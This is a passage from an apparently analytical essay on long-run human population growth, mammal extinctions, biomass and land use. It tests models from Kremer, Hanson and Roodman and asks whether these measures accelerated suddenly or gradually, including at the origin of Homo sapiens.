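He assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology eventually supports more people rather than richer ones. Suppose *n* people with technology *A* produce *An*^α, where α is less than one because land is limited. Output per person is then *An*^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. The population keeps growing until output per person falls to the level at which births equal deaths. Because output per person always returns to that level, *n* grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as *A* in percentage terms.

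He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so technology grows at a rate *gn*, where *g* is a constant. Putting the two assumptions together, and writing *k* for *g*/(1−α), gives

growth rate of *n* = *kn*, so d*n*/d*t* = *kn*²

The increase in numbers is proportional to the square of numbers. It follows that 1/*n* falls at a constant rate *k*, and it must reach zero at some date *T*. So 1/*n* = *k*(*T* − *t*), or

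*n*(*t*) = *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* = 1/*k*

On this curve, a hyperbola, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 10,000 years to go, the next doubling takes 5,000 years and the one after it 2,500. The underlying process stays the same throughout, but on an ordinary graph the curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then shoots upwards.

In Kremer's data, which run from a million years BC to 1990, annual population growth is about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, so *C* is about 190 billion. For *T*, one can use 13 November 2026, the date when the population would become infinite according to a calculation that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made in 1960, apparently in jest. With *T* rounded to 2027, the curve compares with Kremer's series as follows.

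| Year | Kremer's series (millions) | Curve (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 16 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 27 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 63 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 94 |
| 1500 | 425 | 361 |
| 1800 | 900 | 837 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,496 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 5,135 |

Over a million years, a formula with two constants is never wrong about the human population by much more than a factor of five. It then fails completely, because it predicts that the population will soon become infinite. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. Kremer explains the slowdown by adding the assumption that people eventually have fewer children as they get richer.

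He also looks for separate evidence that larger populations invent more, by comparing regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the ice age. If they do, the largest region, which had the most people, should have advanced fastest. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The chance of a random order matching is 1 in 24. But larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and people reached the Americas much later than Africa or Asia, so comparing four regions can't isolate the effect of population.

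### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson sees the same history as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses world economic output instead of population. For most of history this makes little difference, because people lived near subsistence and the output figures come from population estimates. His preferred version has three human modes:

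| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because the change in the model is long, gradual and still under way. Actual output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The change to farming is much sharper, which he attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. In both cases the new mode exists on a small scale long before it dominates, so when the faster sector overtakes the slower one, the growth rate of total output changes but output itself doesn't jump.

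Hanson's curve fits better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. This is unsurprising, because his curve has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three. His data also begin at the start of the hunting mode, so the curve provides no evidence about what happened when *Homo* appeared.

Growth could still accelerate even if its history is a series of separate modes. Hanson assumes that the next mode would speed growth up as much as earlier ones did, and gets a doubling time of about two weeks. But the same reasoning applied to timing predicts that this mode would arrive in 1976 or 1996, both already past.

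### The quality of the early data

The strongest objection to all of these curves is to the data behind them. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a one-off change in the centuries around it explains the record at least as well.

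Even taken at face value, part of Kremer's own table conflicts with his model, which predicts that larger populations grow faster. In the table, the population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but by only 0.04% a year in the first thousand years AD, when it was much larger. Kremer can attribute setbacks to wars and plagues, but that explanation is less convincing for a slowdown that lasted a thousand years.

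The economist David Roodman prefers to ask a broader question, which is whether the growth rate rises with size at all. If the growth rate is proportional to size raised to a power *B*, then *B* = 0 gives exponential growth and *B* = 1 gives Kremer's curve, but with any value above zero the growth rate rises without limit. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel says that he fitted this formula to population figures up to 1700 and got a range of −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but includes exponential growth. He puts little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

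Paul Christiano replied there that a constant rate doesn't fit the usual population figures. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. In Kremer's series, it multiplied by about 42. So growth must have sped up at some point before 1700, unless the figure for AD 1 is badly wrong, which Christiano allows for. If the population merely doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is not far from 42.

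Roodman's main contribution was to add chance to the hyperbolic model, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes all later growth. When he ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, growth exploded before 3000 BC in one run and had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. If he is right, the date of the upturn depended heavily on luck.

He then tested whether the Industrial Revolution was within the range of random variation the model predicts. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier rises. These three results suggest that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. Kremer's tests are less clear. He finds a break in population growth at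 1800 if he leaves out the decades after 1960, but not in the full series.

### How much depends on the curve

The size of a discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula depends on the assumed curve. The formula can be applied to each of the two steepest stretches of Kremer's series before the twentieth century, once with an exponential trend drawn through earlier data and once with the hyperbola above.

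| Rise in population | Ahead of exponential trend | Ahead of hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million to 50 million, 5000–1000 BC | 48,000 years | 30,000 years |
| 425 million to 1.6 billion, 1500–1900 | 1,800 years | none (70 years behind) |

Because the readings are so far apart, these figures mostly reflect lasting changes in growth rate rather than jumps in level. The later rise rests on fairly good data, but for population it disappears when the expected curve is a hyperbola. The rise after farming is large on either curve, but it comes from the figures that Garfinkel traced to one paragraph. Kremer also notes that McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population rises after a major invention and then levels off. They may therefore have introduced the break into their figures themselves.

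Human population growth has sped up enormously. Kremer puts it at less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, and no plausible correction would bring that near the rates of the last three centuries. It is much less certain that growth sped up in sudden steps, especially when farming began, because regional surges are well documented but the world total is guesswork.

Neither curve shows anything unusual at the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Hanson's hunting mode continues through it, and Kremer puts the population at that date at about a million, growing by less than a thousandth of a percent a year. The data are too sparse to rule out a brief surge 300,000 years ago, but even if one occurred, the species was rare for most of the time since.

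## What extinctions, biomass and land use show about ecological impact

A small population can have large effects on other species. According to Our World in Data, there were probably fewer than five million people in the world when many of its largest mammals died out. Ecological impact also includes the weight of people and livestock, land use and the human share of plant growth, which did not all start to rise at the same time.

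### How the extinction rate changed

At least 351 mammal species have died out in the last 126,000 years, 80 of them since 1500. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) used these losses to work out when the extinction rate changed. A species usually outlives its last known fossil, so they first estimated how much longer each one survived. For example, a species that left a datable fossil every 1,000 years on average probably survived for roughly 1,000 years after the last one. They drew 100 possible extinction dates for each species to allow for the uncertainty.

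The best-fitting model has four increases in the extinction rate: 64,000 to 32,000 years ago, 16,000 to 9,500 years ago, 2,300 to 600 years ago, and 180 to 120 years ago. The first two overlap with the arrival of people in Australia and the Americas. The present rate is about 1,700 times the starting rate. At the starting rate, 351 extinctions would have taken about 1.75 million years, and at the present rate they would take about 810 years.

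The figure of 1,700 depends heavily on the baseline, a starting rate that works out at about 0.04 extinctions per species per million years. Andermann and colleagues also cite an average rate of 0.249 for North American mammals over the last 66 million years. The present rate is about 250 times that average.

It's also unclear whether the rate rose in four steps, because this kind of model can only produce constant rates separated by steps. Andermann and colleagues also tried a model in which the extinction rate follows the size of the human population continuously. It reproduced the decline in mammal species with 96.0% accuracy, against 97.8% for the stepped model, and the margins of error overlap. The global record therefore doesn't show whether the extinction rate jumped a few times or rose along with the human population.

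Counting species also hides how uneven the losses were.

| Group | Species 126,000 years ago | Species now | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants and their relatives | 17 | 2 | 88% |
| Sloths and anteaters | 34 | 10 | 71% |
| Horses, rhinoceroses and tapirs | 29 | 16 | 45% |
| Primates | 430 | 407 | 5% |
| Rodents | 2,271 | 2,197 | 3% |
| All mammals | 6,065 | 5,714 | 6% |

Megafauna, often defined as animals over about 45 kg, suffered most. In *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary*, Felisa Smith and colleagues (2018) compared the sizes of mammals that died out with those of mammals that survived. They found that extinctions were more biased toward large species than at any other time in 65 million years of mammal evolution, and that this bias appeared on every continent as hominins spread. It was already present in their earliest period, which began about 125,000 years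 ago. This is well before the first increase that Andermann and colleagues detect, so a total count of species may miss an early impact on only a few large ones.

The measured loss also depends on the area over which species are counted. Andermann and colleagues find that about 7% of the mammal species that lived only in North America died out. *Quantifying the Extent of North American Mammal Extinction* puts the loss at 15–42% of the species in each of the continent's natural regions. Part of the difference is probably that a mammoth species that ranged across the continent counts as one loss for the continent as a whole, but also as a loss in every region where it lived.

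### Climate or people

Some researchers think climate change caused many of the extinctions on the continents. The climate alternated between cold and warm during this period, and the losses in North America came around the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have found little evidence that people hunted many of the species that disappeared. The arrival of people might itself have been a result of climate change, since lower seas opened routes to new land.

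One reply is that climate predicts the extinctions badly. Andermann and colleagues' model was 63.6% accurate when the extinction rate depended on global temperature, and 60.2% accurate when it depended on the speed of temperature change. A model with a constant extinction rate was 59.4% accurate, which is not significantly worse than either. However, this comparison favours human causes to some extent. The number of extinct species can only rise, and human population mostly rose as well, whereas temperature went up and down. Many other steadily rising quantities would also have fitted well. Global temperature also can't capture a drought in one region.

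The timing and pattern of the losses are better evidence against climate as the main cause. On Madagascar, the extinction rate rose between about 4,700 and 1,400 years ago, after people had arrived and long after the ice age had ended. The dates for Australia are less certain. In one of the two models that fit its record, the extinction rate rose when people arrived, but in the other it rose only within the last 360 years.

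A 2024 review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, notes that extinctions occurred in every climate zone and that most of the lost species lived in temperate to tropical regions. Few plants, sea animals or small land animals died out in the same period. A changing climate should have affected many of them, whereas hunters would have preferred large animals, which also breed slowly and so take longer to recover from hunting.

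Genetic evidence from surviving species supports the same conclusion. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) reconstructs the past effective population sizes of 139 large species from their genomes, and finds that their declines match the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than changes in climate. But as with human genomes, a population's division into groups can look like a change in its size.

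People were therefore probably the main cause of the global pattern, though climate may have contributed in some regions. Africa fits this account only with an extra assumption. *Homo sapiens* has lived there longer than anywhere else, yet Africa has lost only 15 of its 1,027 endemic mammal species in the last 126,000 years, with no clear increase in the extinction rate. The usual explanation is that African animals learned or evolved to avoid hominins during their long coexistence, while animals in Australia and the Americas had no earlier contact with them. But if hominins were dangerous enough to change how African animals behaved, they may also have driven some species extinct much earlier.

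### Whether earlier hominins drove animals extinct

Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, looked for such an effect in the fossils of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Only nine of them still live in the region. The rest include sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters. The extinction rate of carnivores above 21 kg rose steeply over the period, while the rate for smaller ones stayed constant.

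The team then tested whether the rate for large carnivores followed temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or average hominin brain volume. Only forest cover and brain volume fitted well, and both fitted better than a model in which the rate changed in steps timed to fit the data. But forests shrank as brains grew, and the two are so closely correlated that the East African fossils are not enough to separate their effects.

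To separate them, Faurby and colleagues studied carnivores in Africa today. Large species make up a smaller share of the carnivores where there is more human activity, whereas forest cover has no consistent effect. From these relationships, the team calculated that past changes in climate and vegetation should have left the share of large carnivores almost constant. But in the fossil record, it fell steadily. Forests also shrank in North America, but hominins were absent for nearly all of this time, and the share of large carnivores there rose from 34–37% to 42–43%.

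The proposed mechanism does not require skilled hunting, because early hominins could have scavenged carcasses or driven predators away from their kills, perhaps with thorny branches. This would have harmed large carnivores most, because they depend on a few big kills. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* disputes this mechanism (kleptoparasitism is stealing food from other animals). It argues from the bones at early sites that hominins hunted small and medium-sized prey themselves, but it accepts that they displaced other predators.

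It is unclear how early the effect began. Faurby and colleagues found no sign that it started later than four million years ago, but average brain volume changed little during the first half of that period. Whether brains mattered from the beginning or only later, a model would therefore make similar predictions for those years. Modern Africa, with its farms, roads and guns, is also a poor guide to what australopiths did. According to *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness*, the number of carnivore species peaked between 3.6 and 3.0 million years ago, then fell both because species went extinct and because far fewer new ones appeared.

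Large plant-eaters have a different history. Tyler Faith and colleagues (2018), in *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, found that herbivores weighing more than a tonne, such as elephants and their extinct relatives, began to decline about 4.6 million years ago, well before any hominin could have hunted them. They attributed the decline to the spread of grassland. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* (2023) supports this, finding that the variety of body sizes and teeth among large herbivores started to fall about five million years ago as the landscape opened up. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (2026) attributes the decline to a shortage of new species, which would be hard to explain by hunting.

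Both groups could be right, because hominins could have competed with sabre-toothed cats for antelope without killing elephants. Faurby and colleagues add that sabre-toothed cats mostly ate medium-sized prey, so losing the largest herbivores would not have starved them. But grassland remains a possible cause of both declines. The evidence is fairly strong that hominins did not start the decline of the largest herbivores, but suggestive at best that they drove large carnivores extinct.

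The shape of the impact curve depends on this dispute. If hominins were already eliminating competitors three or four million years ago, their impact on other species grew over much of the time since the split from the chimpanzee lineage, and the later extinctions accelerated an old trend. If they had almost no effect until about 125,000 years ago, their impact went from roughly nothing to the loss of most of the world's largest land animals in less than 2% of the time since the split. Starting near zero would also make any jump look enormous.

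Neither version shows a leap at the origin of *Homo sapiens*. The first increase Andermann and colleagues find came at least 230,000 years after the earliest known members of the species. Even the earliest losses in Smith's data came more than 150,000 years after those first known members.

### The weight of people, livestock and wild mammals

Extinction is a late sign of impact, because a species can shrink to a few hundred animals and still count as surviving. Andermann and colleagues expect about 30 more mammal extinctions by 2100 if the present rate continues, but 558 when they account for how threatened many living species already are. Biomass, the total mass of living things, shows population declines much sooner.

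In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of earlier studies to estimate the biomass of every major group of organisms, in tonnes of carbon. They concluded that the total mass of wild mammals is now about a sixth of what it was before people began to reduce their numbers. Over the same period, the mass of all mammals, including people and livestock, rose about fourfold.

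Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, improved the figures for wild species. They collected estimates of the total number of animals for several hundred species and multiplied each by the animal's average weight. For the remaining species they used a statistical model. Counts were available for only about 6% of land species, but according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), these make up most of the mass. The same article combines this work with older estimates and a later series by Greenspoon's team that begins in 1850. The result for land mammals, in millions of tonnes of live weight, is roughly this:

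| Time | Wild | People and domesticated animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost none | 120 |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | less than 1 | 90 |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Now | 20 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Between 10,000 years ago and 1850, the total grew at an average rate that would double it about every 6,600 years. Since 1850, it has doubled about every 80 years. The growth rate increased greatly, but we can't tell from the table when, because it has no figures between the start of farming and 1850.

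Most of the added mass is livestock. People make up 36% of mammal biomass today, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, including those in the sea, 5%. Cattle alone weigh slightly more in total than people. People and domesticated animals together weighed almost nothing 10,000 years ago, so livestock and pets account for about three-fifths of the mass the two groups have added. The human share has grown since 1850, however. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that human mass has risen by roughly 700% since then and domesticated animal mass by 400%.

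The total biomass of wild mammals on land and at sea fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million over the same years. Most of this loss was at sea, where biomass fell from 130 million tonnes to 40 million, largely because of industrial whaling in the mid-twentieth century. The impact on sea mammals was therefore much more recent and concentrated than the impact on large land mammals, which began tens of thousands of years earlier.

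### How uncertain the biomass figures are

Researchers know the total mass of people quite precisely, but not that of wild animals. Santini and colleagues used local population densities instead of total counts and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, more than double Greenspoon's figure for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that about 85% of this mass comes from ten species, and that the method gives unreasonably high population estimates. Even if Santini's team is right, livestock weigh more than ten times as much as the 158 species combined.

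Estimates of wild animal numbers before the extinctions are far more uncertain, and they affect the result much more. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, argue that the usual figure is too low by a factor of three or four. They estimate that open country suitable for large herds once covered 62 million square kilometres and supported about 10 tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre. Adding one tonne per square kilometre for poorer land gives about 700 million tonnes. An independent estimate based on methane trapped in ancient ice gives about 800 million tonnes. On these figures, the total mass of large herbivores and livestock today is only slightly above its natural level.

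Their density may be too high, since several of the places it is based on are unusually rich East African reserves. The average for fairly productive protected areas in Africa is closer to 7 tonnes per square kilometre. Using 7 instead of 10 would reduce the total to about 500 million tonnes, and today's mammals would weigh about twice as much as those of the past, rather than the nine times shown in the table above.

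A higher baseline makes human impact look modest when measured by the growth in total mass, but even more severe when measured by the loss of wild animals. If there were once 700 million tonnes of wild land mammals and 20 million tonnes remain, their mass has fallen by 97%, rather than the 83% in the table.

Mass is an incomplete guide to influence. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that termites weigh about as much as people, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill. Mammals are also a tiny part of life on Earth, and by weight the main human effect on living things has been to remove trees. According to the same census, the total mass of plants has roughly halved since the start of civilisation, a loss of about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, while the mass of mammals has increased by about 0.13 billion tonnes.

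### Early land use

For *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (2019), Lucas Stephens and colleagues asked more than 250 archaeologists how common foraging, herding and farming had been in 146 regions at ten points between 10,000 years ago and 1850. They concluded that foragers, farmers and herders had already transformed much of the planet by 3,000 years ago. This is earlier than many global reconstructions had assumed, but it rests on expert judgement, and some regions are much better known than others.

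Erle Ellis and colleagues (2021) go further back in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*. They combined maps of past population and land use to estimate that people already lived on nearly three-quarters of the world's land 12,000 years ago, and they argue that most land now described as wild has a long history of human use. But people can live on land without changing it much. Foragers who occasionally burned the undergrowth changed the land far less than a cattle ranch does, so a measure that counts both as used land will rise early and then level off.

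Andermann and colleagues found this problem in their own data. The total area people occupied predicts past extinctions with 97.1% accuracy, but it has barely changed for 10,000 years, so it fits the recent increase in extinctions less well. How intensively people used the land also matters.

### The human share of plant growth

Ecologists measure the intensity of land use by the human share of net primary production, the plant matter that grows each year after plants have met their own energy needs. Almost all land animals ultimately depend on it for food. The usual method compares what natural vegetation would produce with what remains in the ecosystem after harvest (Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023, *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production*). Suppose a forest would grow 10 tonnes of plant matter a year. If people replace it with a field that grows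 7 tonnes and harvest 5, only 2 tonnes remain for other species. The human share is 8 of the original 10 tonnes, because it includes the 3 tonnes of growth lost by replacing the forest as well as the 5 tonnes harvested.

Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues (2013) applied this method to the twentieth century in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*. The human share rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. Population grew fourfold and economic output 17-fold, but the share rose much more slowly, mainly because farmers grew more food on each hectare. Those higher yields depended on fertiliser and fuel, so some of the impact moved elsewhere. By 2007, factories accounted for 55% of all the nitrogen converted from the air into forms that plants can use, according to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world*.

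Other estimates of the human share are higher. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* gives about 40%, while *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* quotes a classic estimate of 33%. Much of the spread arises because some researchers count plant matter that people affect indirectly, while others count only what people harvest or prevent from growing. The share can never go far beyond 100%, so unlike population or economic output, it can't keep doubling.

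The share in Krausmann's series took about 11,000 years of farming to reach 13%, then roughly doubled over the next 95 years without a jump. That is a marked acceleration, but we can't tell from these figures when it began.

### The vote on an Anthropocene epoch

When a working group proposed a new epoch, the Anthropocene, geologists had to decide whether human impact had a single starting date. The proposal put the start of the epoch in 1952, when plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests began to settle around the world, and used the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario as the reference site. In March 2024, the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

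Supporters of the proposal pointed to the rapid growth after 1950 in population, energy use and pollution, which left a clear and nearly simultaneous trace in sediments worldwide. In 2020, the mass of everything people had made, such as buildings, roads and plastic, overtook the mass of all living things, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*. But this would have happened even if both masses had changed smoothly, so the date alone is not evidence of a discontinuity.

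Opponents objected that a start in 1952 would leave out the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which had already changed much of the planet. Some of them, including Ellis, prefer to call the Anthropocene an event, which needs no official start date. Geologists use "event" for changes that spread over long periods and began at different times in different places, such as the build-up of oxygen in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago.

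The vote did not establish that human impact grew gradually. An epoch needs a boundary that geologists can find in rock or sediment everywhere, and plutonium could provide one even if nothing else had changed suddenly in 1952. But a surge in impact might leave no such boundary if it reached each continent at a different time, as the extinctions of large mammals did.

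## The four measures under one test, and why they diverge

Brain size, cognition, population and ecological impact are measured in different units and over different periods, so their curves are hard to compare directly. One solution is to split each series at some date and calculate how much faster it grew afterwards.

Dividing the rate of growth after the split by the rate before it gives a ratio. AI Impacts' formula gives the size of the change in years of past progress. If each rate is an average over its whole period, the two results are linked:

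size = years after the split × (ratio − 1)

AI Impacts also calculates past rates from the first and last readings of a period, instead of fitting a line to all of them.

Percentage growth is easiest to read as a doubling time. A doubling is 0.693 log units, the natural logarithm of 2. Dividing that by Gingerich's long-term rate for brain volume, 0.416 log units per million years, gives a doubling time of about 1.7 million years. When he groups the skulls into 100,000-year bins, the rate is 0.379 and the doubling time is about 1.8 million years.

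The human population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 8.3 billion now, doubling eleven times in 12,000 years, or once every 1,090 years on average. In Kremer's series, it had doubled only five times in the previous 990,000 years, or once every 198,000 years.

| Measure | Split | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 1 million years ago | doubles in 2.1 million years | doubles in 1.6 million years | 1.3 | 260,000 years |
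| Population | 10,000 BC | doubles in 198,000 years | doubles in 1,090 years | 180 | 2.2 million years |
| Mass of all land mammals, with people and livestock | 1850 | doubles in 6,600 years | doubles in 80 years | 80 | 14,000 years |
| Mammal species lost | 126,000 years ago | one per 5,000 years | one per 360 years | 14 | 1.6 million years |
| Cognitive ability | – | unknown | unknown | – | – |

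The brain row runs from 446 ml in *Australopithecus afarensis*, about 3.4 million years ago, through the two African skulls of 995 ml to the ice-age average of 1,499 ml. The mammal mass row is split at 1850 only because there is no estimate between the start of farming and that date. The early extinction rate is the starting rate estimated by Andermann and colleagues.

The change in brain growth is almost 20 times as large as the change in mammal mass, even though brain growth barely sped up. Over a million years, a modest increase in pace adds up to many years of progress at the old pace. The ratio of the new pace to the old is therefore the better guide when comparing measures over such different periods.

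All four rows also show a lasting change in growth rate rather than a jump. AI Impacts accepts a new, faster trend once two measurements in a row exceed what the old trend predicted. Under that rule, most of the eleven doublings would count as ordinary growth at the new rate.

### Why cognition has no figure

We can't calculate how fast cognitive ability changed before or after any split, because the only test scores come from living species. Even a score from an extinct hominin wouldn't settle the matter, as the puzzle with ten equally hard steps shows. Suppose a hominin lived halfway in time between the common ancestor and living people, and its reliability at each step was also exactly halfway between theirs. If the ancestor performed like a living chimpanzee, it would get each step right 79.4% of the time, compared with 89% for the hominin and 98.5% for living people.

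Ability rose equally in both halves of the period when measured by success at each step, so the ratio is 1. The scores for success at the whole puzzle are 10%, 31% and 86%, which give a ratio of 2.6. The numbers of successes per failure are 0.11, 0.45 and 6.1, which give a ratio of about 17. Brain size and population, by contrast, are measured in millilitres and people, which have a natural zero, so the only choice left is whether to compare amounts or percentages.

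The number of steps in making a stone tool can be tracked through time, but it reflects what a group had learned as well as what its members could work out on their own. Using it to measure individual ability would assume an answer to one of the disputed questions.

### Changing the axis, the dates and the clock

The ratios for brain size and population change, sometimes enormously, when the calculation is set up differently.

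| Version of the test | Brain volume | Population |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.3 | 180 |
| Amounts instead of percentages | 2.3 | 177,000 |
| Split at the origin of *Homo sapiens*, ending before farming | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Generations of 25 years | 1.3 | 180 |
| Years of human life lived | no data | 1.4 |

A linear axis shows growth in absolute numbers. The population grew on average by about four people a year before 10,000 BC and has grown by about 690,000 a year since. At the old rate, the increase since then would have taken 2.1 billion years. But even steady percentage growth looks like acceleration on a linear axis, because each doubling adds more people than the last. Percentages suit a population better, since the number of births depends on how many people there already are.

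Moving the split to 300,000 years ago tests the origin of *Homo sapiens* directly. The two Jebel Irhoud skulls average 1,421 ml, already close to the ice-age figure, so brain growth slowed after that date. Two skulls are thin evidence, but they do not support a leap. Population growth sped up by a factor of 1.6 if the later period ends before farming. The factor is 10 if the period runs to the present, but that includes an increase that came with farming and could be mistaken for an effect of the species' origin.

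The choice of dates matters for brains too. Foley, in *Mosaic evolution and the pattern of transitions in the hominin lineage*, gives round figures of 400 ml at the start, 900 ml half a million years ago and 1,400 ml recently. If the series starts five million years ago, as his overall rate implies, brains grew about 5 times faster in the last half million years than before in percentage terms, and 9 times faster in millilitres. Foley deliberately set the 900 ml figure low to make recent growth look as fast as it plausibly could. Even then the increase is about 1 ml per thousand years, which he considers small enough to be ordinary evolution.

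Counting time in generations instead of years doesn't change the ratios if generations were always the same length. But if early hominins had children at 20 on average and later ones at 30, the ratio for brains would rise from 1.3 to 1.9.

Measuring time in years of human life makes far more difference. One calendar year with a million people alive counts as a million years of life, so each calendar year counts for more as the population grows. Assuming smooth growth between the data points in Kremer's series, each doubling before 10,000 BC took about 184 billion years of life, and each doubling since has taken about 132 billion, so the great acceleration almost disappears. His model predicts this, because if every person is equally likely to invent something, growth per year of life stays constant. However, the calculation relies on the same doubtful early figures. Calendar time is the right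 measure for how quickly the world changed, but years of life are better for judging whether people had become more inventive.

In all these versions, brain growth never changes pace by more than a factor of nine, and neither brain size nor population has its main change at the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Population growth sped up far more after the ice age than at the origin of the species, unless time is measured in years of life.

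The extinction result is less robust because it depends on the baseline extinction rate. At the average rate for North American mammals over the last 66 million years, the 351 losses would have taken about 250,000 years rather than 1.75 million, and the ratio would fall from 14 to about 2. The recent acceleration is more robust because it is large on either baseline.

### Flat pasts and zeros

The size of a discontinuity depends on dividing by the past rate, so a measure that was barely growing can produce almost any answer. Suppose there were a million people 300,000 years ago. Reasonable estimates for 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 10 million, and the choice has these consequences:

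| People in 10,000 BC | Earlier doubling time | Size of the later change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 87,000 years | 0.8 million years |
| 4 million | 145,000 years | 1.6 million years |
| 1.1 million | 2.1 million years | 27 million years |
| 1 million | none | infinite |

Every row has between ten and thirteen doublings since 10,000 BC. Nearly all the difference in the last column comes from guesses about the earlier period, when there was hardly any growth. A very large number of years in that column can therefore mean that later growth was fast, that earlier growth was slow, or that nobody knows the earlier figures.

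The past rate can also be negative. The total mass of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes to 90 million before farming, as large animals died out, so a split at the start of farming would give a meaningless negative ratio. Livestock and the human share of plant growth from farming both started at zero, so they have no past rate. For measures like these, the amount of growth and the time it took are more informative.

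### Numbers and impact per person

Total impact is population multiplied by impact per person. The percentage growth rates of the two add up to the growth rate of total impact, so we can see which contributed more.

The mass of people and their domesticated animals is an example. Four million foragers at perhaps 50 kg each would have weighed 0.2 million tonnes in total, and they had almost no domesticated animals. Today the total is 1,100 million tonnes, or about 130 kg per person. That is 12.4 doublings, of which 11 came from population growth and only 1.4 from the extra mass per person. The mass per person has fallen since 1850, when it was roughly 170 kg.

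The human share of plant growth roughly doubled during the twentieth century while the population grew fourfold, so the average person's share roughly halved. Over the same period, economic output per person roughly quadrupled. Whether a modern person has more impact than an earlier one therefore depends on the kind of impact.

Extinctions are different, because many of the largest mammals disappeared when at most a few million people were alive. On Kremer's population figures, one mammal species died out for every 3.6 billion person-years between 126,000 years ago and 1500, and one for every 10 billion since then. The lower rate doesn't mean that people have become less destructive, because the most vulnerable species went first and many of those now in decline have not yet died out.

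The measures also differ in whether they describe individuals or groups. Brain volume and working memory are properties of an individual, while population size and shared techniques are properties of a group. A person who left home for good would keep the same brain but lose access to most of what other people knew how to do. So individual abilities could stay the same for 100,000 years while the group's technology, numbers and impact changed greatly.

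But population measures still depend on what individuals can do. If individuals changed slowly, the fast change in their populations needs an explanation.

### How gradual changes can have sudden effects

One possibility is that success required several abilities together. Foley finds that the most distinctive hominins first appeared at points spread across the whole record, about 7, 4.2, 2.8, 1.8, 0.7 and 0.2 million years ago. He identifies three broad phases of change, first in movement and habitat, then in technology and diet, and finally in cognition and culture. He also warns that the phases are not equally sharply defined. The first two each lasted over a million years, so several changes as quick as the last phase could be hidden within them.

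If a large population needed all of these changes, it could not appear until the last one was in place. Even if it did not strictly need them all, abilities that multiply each other's effects produce late growth. Suppose success is the product of five abilities, each of which rises steadily from 1 to 2. Halfway through, each is at 1.5 and the product is 7.6. By the end it is 32, so nearly four-fifths of the gain comes in the second half.

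Copying accuracy can have a similar effect. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* draws on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, who studied how accurately people must copy one another for culture to build up. Suppose each person who has a skill passes it to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability *p*. The inventor has it for certain, the next person with probability *p*, the one after that with probability *p*², and so on. The expected length of the chain is

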